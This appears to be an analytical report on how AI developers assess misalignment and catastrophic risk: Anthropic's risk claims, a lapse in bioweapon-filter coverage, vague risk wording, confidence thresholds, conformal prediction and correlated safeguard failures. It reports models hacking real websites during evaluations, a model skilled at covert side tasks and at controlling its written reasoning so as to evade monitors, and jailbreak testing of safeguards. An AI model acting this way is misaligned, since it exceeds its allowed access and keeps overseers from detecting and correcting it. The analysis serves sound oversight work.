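Here pᵢ is the probability that misalignment of type i occurs, hᵢ is the expected harm if it does, and uᵢ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The three types are misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a broad range of a model's work ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations ("context-dependent"). Anthropic argues for a low total with eight claims:

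| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Severe unknown misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that is context-dependent is low (with less confidence than Claim 3) |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
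| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The eight listed routes to harm are sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose is low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to reason, plan or act against the developer's wishes without leaving signs that its checks would detect. Claim 1 is not a term in the formula, but Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

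Anthropic often argues that it has looked for a problem and found no sign of one. The strength of this argument depends on the model's covert capabilities. If a misaligned model without such capabilities would leave visible signs 99% of the time, finding none cuts the odds of misalignment a hundredfold. If a misaligned model with them would leave signs only 20% of the time, finding none cuts the odds by a factor of 1.25.

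The same premise supports the claim that safeguards would work, since staff can't stop what they don't detect. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Chance of severe hidden misalignment | Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Claim 1 is true | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| If Claim 1 is false | 20% | 80% | 16% |

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. An assessor who allows for this in each column separately gets about a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and a 5% chance of failed safeguards, and multiplies them to get about 1 in 1,000 for both together. But both chances are high in the same cases, so the chance of both is actually about 1 in 120. An assessor who rates each term "low" and then combines the ratings makes the same mistake, because this counts the safeguards as a second line of defence even in cases where they would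 fail too.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but finds the evidence for it weak, because much of it comes from tests that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize. Mowshowitz also disputes Claim 6, arguing that safeguards are unlikely to work against pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. Mowshowitz considers the list of eight routes useful but thinks it cannot rule out routes that aren't on it.

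Signs of misbehaviour also help only if someone looks at them. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet, and in three cases they hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI. Anthropic found that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope, and that the models never tried to hide the evidence. The incidents are therefore consistent with Claim 1, but they count against the assumption that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour when models leave signs of it.

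Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, bears more directly on Claim 1. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Internal monitoring found no strategic deception, but this is less reassuring when the model may be better at hiding deception. The rating stayed at "low".

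### Why "low" and not "very low"

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the August report that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic chose "low" instead because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The Next Web concludes that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty rather than new evidence.

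That distinction doesn't hold up, because the incidents showed that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed for a long time, which affects how far to trust an argument based on seeing no warning signs. If an argument for a "very low" risk may be wrong, the risk is higher than "very low" under the formula for flawed arguments. Anthropic was therefore right to raise the rating, even if nothing in the argument had changed.

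A simpler reason for the higher rating (Claim 8) is that the total risk includes the risk from deliberately created misalignment, so it can't be "very low" if that risk alone is "low". Mowshowitz makes this point and also favors the higher rating because of general uncertainty.

The change is hard to read as a trend. If the earlier ratings reported the risk that the arguments implied, and the August rating also allows for the possibility that those arguments are wrong, the ratings are on different scales. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 posed "very low" risk on 24 July, three weeks before the company published the new rating. The change does not show that the models became several times more dangerous in those weeks.

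Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report with access to internal documents, and the model wrote that senior staff had also disagreed about the decision, with some arguing for each rating. It called the report largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The criticisms are more useful than the praise, because outside reviewers can check them against the record, while the praise is weak evidence coming from a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

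### The eleven-month filter gap

The August report also revises one of February's ratings. Since May 2025 Anthropic had used filters on its more capable models to block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges with no filter and no log for reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but had vetted many of them inadequately.

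When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from contractors testing the model's safeguards. Staff read all 62, plus 30 random transcripts from the contractors' tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

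That is reassuring but falls short of near certainty. The exercises account for 378 of the marked transcripts, and finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 doesn't rule out, at 95% confidence, that about 34 of the 378 contain some. The review would also miss any misuse that Sonnet 5 had failed to mark. Planted examples could measure how often that happens.

Anthropic originally rated the February risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It has since raised that rating to "low" and acknowledges that it had not considered the feedback platforms. The February argument may have been sound for the traffic it covered, but it left out 133 million exchanges, much as the Castle Bravo designers' model left out one reaction.

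The case also shows that people can sometimes find an error in a safety rating without waiting for a catastrophe. Anthropic learned that February's rating was wrong by checking an assumption behind it, not from an attack. The rating assumed that Anthropic's filters covered the relevant traffic, and they didn't. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it think other unknown problems of this kind were more likely. That is a reason to be less certain of its other ratings too, since any of them could depend on a safeguard that isn't running.

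### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Developers also make claims about whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI had taken a similar approach to biology in July 2025, when it applied its safeguards for "High" capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

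Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels. But the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which meant a later version might reach the critical level within months.

Two companies could use "not reached" and "cannot rule out" for the same estimate. Suppose each thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. A company that requires proof of danger will report that the model has not reached the threshold, while one that requires proof of safety will report that it cannot rule out that the model has. To compare such statements, readers need to know which rule each company follows and how high a probability it would tolerate.

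A developer's claim about whether a model crosses a safety threshold can also change because the developer revises the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely track the danger it was concerned about. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report concludes that Anthropic's models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have been enough to meet the old threshold.

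These claims are also becoming harder to test. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before about Model 2's ability to automate research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A model that gets full marks on a test could be just above the highest level the test can measure or far beyond it.

### What number does "very low" stand for?

Readers understand such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

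The problem may be worse for small risks. European guidelines for medicines use "very rare" for side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. In research published in 2002, the psychologist Dianne Berry and colleagues asked members of the public what the phrase meant, and the average answer was about 4%, 400 times the official maximum. Experts don't share a scale either. "Very unlikely" means 0% to 10% in reports by the UN's climate panel and 5% to 20% in American intelligence reports.

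These organizations have at least published definitions of their risk terms. Anthropic's summary table for February 2026 rates risks only in words, and the company uses "low" both as a rating and as a general description. The table rates three of the four risks "very low", but just below it the company describes all four as "low". METR's first review puts the sabotage risk at "low" in one place and "very low" in another.

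The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the risk from automated research stayed at "low", although February's table lists it as "very low". Anthropic also wrote in September that it "continues" to assess that risk as low, so readers cannot tell when, or whether, the rating changed.

Terms like "low" can hide a steady increase in risk when they have no numerical range. Suppose the risk was 1 in 10,000 for one model and tripled with each of the next three. It would then be about 1 in 370, and the developer could have described each new model's risk as "very low, but higher than before". Undefined terms also make it hard to add up risks. Eight routes to catastrophe that each have a "low" risk add up to as much as 8% if "low" means 1%, but no more than 0.08% if it means 0.01%.

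Even if a developer gave a number, readers would need to know what it measured. In the February report, Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that greatly raises the chance of a later catastrophe, for example by half. Suppose such sabotage has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would raise the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 6%. The extra risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 5,000. In August, Anthropic instead rated expected harm, which is not a probability.

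A claim can be scored only if it gives a probability, a clearly defined event, a deadline, and a way to decide whether the event happened. "Very low risk of contributing to a later catastrophe" gives none of these. If a catastrophe happened in 2035, a developer could say that "very low" never meant zero, or that the model's contribution was too small to count.

The best argument for using words instead of numbers is that a number can suggest knowledge nobody has. Anthropic could not agree on a figure in 2025. If it had published "0.02%", people would have quoted the figure without the assumptions behind it, and might have treated a later change to 0.03% as a measured increase. A company might also adjust its assumptions until the figure fell below an agreed limit.

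These are good reasons not to publish a single precise number, but a developer can give a range. Even a range as wide as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 by the end of 2027" is more informative than "very low", partly because it shows how little the developer knows. If the assessors disagree, the company can publish each person's estimate so that readers can see how far apart they are.

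## What extreme confidence should count for in deployment decisions

An AI agent wants to delete some files that it believes nobody uses. Deleting them gains 1 if the agent is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong. At a stated confidence of 99.99%, the expected result is

$$0.9999\times 1-0.0001\times 1000\approx 0.90$$

so letting the agent go ahead looks worthwhile. If claims like this are right only 98% of the time, the expected result is a loss of about 19. The break-even threshold for these stakes is about 99.9%, which lies between the two figures.

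The same error in confidence matters much less when mistakes are cheap:

| Loss if wrong | Expected result at 99.99% | Expected result at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | −19.02 |

A developer can make deployment worthwhile by making the agent more reliable or its mistakes less harmful. By the rule of three, showing that the agent is right more than 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 trials without an error. Keeping a backup for a month might reduce the loss per mistake from 1,000 to 10, and letting the agent delete files would then be worthwhile even if it were right only 98% of the time.

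A developer choosing between agents for this job should also compare them at thresholds around 99.9%. Wu and colleagues note that safety-critical users of BAS can change the weight it gives to different thresholds, and here nearly all the weight should go to those around 99.9%.

### Acting only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system acts on answers above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but more work for people. The benefit also depends on how many errors the person catches. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time and each review costs 0.2. Sending every deletion to a reviewer is then worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 96% of the errors.

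Confidence figures can be useful in deployment decisions even when they are imperfect. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options without writing any text. It answered 85.2% of 1,273 questions about hazardous biology correctly, and 97.1% of the 60% on which it was most confident.

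But the error rate above a fixed threshold varied widely between tests. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, JEV was wrong on 3.9% of 848 in the biology test, 7.5% of 550 in a cybersecurity test and 38.1% of 21 in a test on scientific literature. The last figure is based on only eight errors, and its 95% interval runs from 21% to 59%, but even the lower end is more than twice the 10% error rate that a user might expect.

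A user who gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 9 from a wrong one breaks even when 90% of the answers are right. If that user acted on every answer to which JEV assigned more than 90% confidence, they would gain about 0.61 points per answer in the biology test and lose about 2.8 per answer in the literature test. A confidence threshold that works on one task can therefore fail badly on another.

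JEV also returns a separate "confidence" figure, which is easy to misread. It is the highest probability, rescaled so that an even spread over the options gives 0. A "confidence" of 90% means a probability of 95% when there are two options and 92.5% when there are four. Because JEV rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the 99.9% threshold for deleting files would fall between its two highest possible values, 99% and 100%.

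Sometimes a model's confidence stops helping to identify its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images and made the images progressively worse. As it did, abstaining on the least confident 10% of images gradually stopped improving accuracy, and for the most overconfident models it eventually reduced accuracy. These were not language models, but the same could happen to any system that remains confident when its inputs change.

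Under selective prediction, people review only the cases where the model has low confidence, so they can miss its confident errors. A developer should also check a random sample of the high-confidence cases. If claims the agent makes with 99.99% confidence are right only 98% of the time, 100 random checks have an 87% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 1% if the claims are calibrated.

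### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method meant to replace trust in a model's confidence with a guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers, and the guarantee is that the set will contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

To build such sets, a tester might start with 99 questions whose answers are known. For each one, the tester calculates a score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and then finds the 90th lowest score. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than that cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its right answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so the set has a 90% chance of including the right answer.

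This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a worse model will produce larger sets. A 99.99% guarantee still requires at least 9,999 questions with known answers, because with fewer the method has to include every possible answer in the set.

The 90% is also an average over questions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can meet a 90% target by covering every familiar case and missing every unfamiliar one. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) found this to some extent in models that match images to text, which could have fairly high average coverage while failing severely on particular classes of image.

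An agent that needs one answer, and so acts only when the set contains just one, can also be wrong more often than the promised average suggests. Suppose half of the sets contain several answers and always include the right one, and the other half contain a single answer that is right 80% of the time. Overall, the sets include the right answer 90% of the time, as promised, but the agent will be wrong one time in five when it acts.

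The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the developer runs the model differently. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, using prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. When the settings were the same in calibration and in use, the sets contained it 90.2% of the time. When the temperature or numerical precision differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

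Lowering the temperature makes the model's probabilities more extreme, as in temperature scaling. If a right answer is a quarter as probable as the leading answer at a temperature of 2, it is only 1/256 as probable at a temperature of 0.5. A cut-off chosen at the higher temperature will then often exclude it. Companies change such settings to save memory or speed up responses, and may not think of this as changing the model.

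In a related method, conformal risk control, the developer picks the most permissive threshold for selective prediction that keeps the upper confidence bound on the error rate below a limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) applied it to school science questions with a 10% limit on the error rate. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 85% of the questions and got 7% of those wrong on average, compared with 12.6% when it had to answer everything.

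Then they made the test harder. The calibration questions were split evenly among easy, medium and hard, but half of the new test questions were hard. Qwen exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, although the method was supposed to keep that figure below 5%. Even without the change, it had exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, perhaps partly because of chance variation in the test samples.

A new prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning did more damage, raising the error rate from about 7% to 20% under the old threshold. Choosing a new threshold on questions asked with the new prompt brought the error rate back to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions also helped when the mix of questions changed, and Qwen then stayed within the limit in every trial.

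These repairs work only if someone notices the change and has enough marked examples from the new conditions. Salem and colleagues found that for a 10% limit, 25 examples were too few and a few hundred were usually enough.

### When two safeguards fail together

Two checks that each miss 1% of harmful actions will together miss one in 10,000, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose both checks read the same activity log, and 0.5% of harmful actions never appear in it. Both checks will miss those actions. If each also independently misses about 0.5% of the harmful actions that do appear, each still misses 1% in total. But together they miss about one in 200, fifty times as many as they would if all their errors were independent.

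A third check that reads the same log would barely lower this rate. A much worse check that misses 10% of harmful actions but monitors network traffic would cut it to about one in 2,000, if its errors were unrelated to gaps in the log. A developer adding a safeguard should therefore ask what it can detect when the existing ones fail, as well as how accurate it is on its own.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten will fail at once in one of every 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but in one of every ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of the methods' failure modes are shared.

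Experiments with AI judges give an idea of how strong the connection can be. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their ten main judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

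$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which is about 3.5 here. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

The same correlation does more harm when errors are rarer. If two checks each miss a share p of cases, they both miss

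$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checks each miss 1% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss the same case 56 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay at 0.56 for errors that rare, but assuming independence gives about the right figure only if the correlation is very close to zero.

Using another company's model for the second check may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one. In both studies, more accurate models shared more errors. Adding five small open models to a panel of six stronger ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

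Passing difficult cases from a cheap model to an expensive one does not always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared JEV with language models on marking written work and found that the language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even when set to reason at length.

Overlapping safeguards can still be worth having, even if they sometimes fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment on separately written programs, using AI agents instead of human programmers. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

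A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131, but the average would have been below one per million if failures had been independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found that voting helped, but it gave less than half the gain expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when the same model had written all the programs.

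Testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal this problem, because the two log-reading checks would each miss 1% of cases whether or not their errors overlapped. The developer has to run both checks on the same planted cases. If both miss the same one case in 200, a few hundred planted cases would probably reveal it. Supporting a claim that both miss only one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases, with none missed by both.

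### Releasing a model when nobody can show that the risk is tiny

Releasing a model is the same kind of decision as deleting files, but the possible loss is much larger and nobody can measure its probability well. If a developer cannot show that the risk is below the break-even threshold, it can try to change the decision instead of the estimate.

| Option | How it can help | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
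| Staged release | Exposes errors while few people use the model | The harm appears only at large scale, or the model behaves well until later |
| Reversible steps | Limit the loss from a mistake | The harm happens before anyone reacts, or others already have copies |
| Outside review | Finds flaws that the developer overlooked | The reviewers see only the developer's evidence |
| Limits on use | Block the most dangerous uses | Users get round them, or the danger arises inside the company |
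| Waiting | Gives time for tests and better safeguards | Nobody uses the time to reduce the risk |

Staged release works best against frequent errors. If the agent's 99.99% claims are right only 98% of the time, 10,000 unchecked deletions would lose about 190,000. Checking the first 100 would probably reveal the problem before it did any damage. But a small trial reveals little about a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, even if nothing goes wrong.

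Anthropic has used several of these options for its Mythos models. In April 2026, it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company made sufficient safeguards a condition of wider access.

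In June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for selected organizations and had some of those safeguards removed. When Fable's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar division for the November models, in which organizations apply for access to Mythos.

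The June release was also reversible. Anthropic suspended access to both models and later restored it. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the suspension to government directives. A company can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls, but not one that people have already downloaded. Even a quick withdrawal may come too late, since Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

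The evidence for Fable's safeguards was good but not nearly enough to justify near certainty. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. If hours of testing were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about one per 330 hours, and a determined group of attackers could easily spend more time than that. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards such a technique in a brief test. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

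### The cost of too much caution

Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as stricter than ideal and says they sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate differed greatly between users, much as coverage in conformal prediction can differ between groups. Because most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, a biologist lost much of the benefit of the new one, while a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards.

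Most of the requests that such a system catches may be harmless. If one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the safeguards take effect in 5% of sessions, at least 499 of every 500 interventions are false alarms. That can still be sensible if a false alarm does little harm and a missed attack does a great deal. Passing the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it makes each false alarm less harmful, which justifies accepting more of them.

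Delaying deployment also means losing the benefits of using the model. Suppose each month of use is worth 1 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000. A three-month delay that halves a 0.1% risk of catastrophe prevents an expected loss of 5, more than the 3 lost by waiting. If the risk is only 0.01%, the same delay prevents an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the 3 lost. If the developer learns nothing and changes nothing during the delay, it prevents no loss at either level of risk.

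Too much caution can also make warnings useless. If a developer says that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability for every new model, safe or not, readers have no reason to worry more about one model than another. They may then ignore the warning when it matters. Overseers who want to be heard need to be able to say that some models are less worrying than others, preferably with a number.

### Holding overseers to their estimates

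One proposal would replace words such as "very low" with numerical ranges. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of damage above a stated amount is no more than some percentage. The second claim is weaker, but a developer may be able to defend it with more confidence, and a decision-maker can compare it with a risk limit.

Few companies have set such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted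 the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make much of the improvement by copying one another. The grades cover written policies, which may differ from what companies do.

A second proposal is for overseers to make dated predictions that others can score. Forecasting tournaments do this routinely, and researchers have scored Canadian intelligence forecasts this way. Anthropic's published risk ratings are too vague to score, but assessors could turn some of the assumptions behind them into predictions. For example, before the February 2026 report, an assessor could have given a probability that an audit within six months would find the biological weapons filters running on all the traffic they were meant to cover. An assessor who said 99% would have had a log loss of 4.6 nats when Anthropic found the gap in coverage, compared with 0.7 for one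 who said 50%.

A realistic record of an assessor's past predictions could not support a claim of 99.99% confidence, but it could quickly show if the assessor's 99% predictions fail one time in ten.

Assessors could also game the scores by adding predictions that were never in doubt, so somebody else should choose the questions and put the same ones to several assessors. A developer that predicts its safeguards will survive outside testing could make that result more likely by giving the testers less time. The prediction therefore has to include the terms of the test.

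Overseers can also state in advance what evidence would change a rating. Stelling and colleagues describe this as setting two thresholds, one for a sign of danger and one for how well safeguards must work once that sign appears. Companies have partly adopted this through their capability thresholds. But under most of the twelve policies, the company only "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is unclear who would decide. A useful commitment would also list changes that invalidate earlier test results, such as a new system prompt or a different numerical precision.

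Developers have tried publishing records more than any of the other proposals. Anthropic has published its ratings, corrections to some of them and outside criticism. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies in the industry had weakened their commitments without explaining why, and that outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable revision from a lowered standard without a log of changes. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit.

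Research on AI safety has a similar gap. In a small pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. Navaie proposes several levels of disclosure, so that reviewers could check evidence that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish in full.

According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, although what counts as a violation is unclear. This penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. They would have less reason if a rule required them to state a probability, a defined event and a date, and fined them for leaving these out but not for an honest forecast that turned out wrong.
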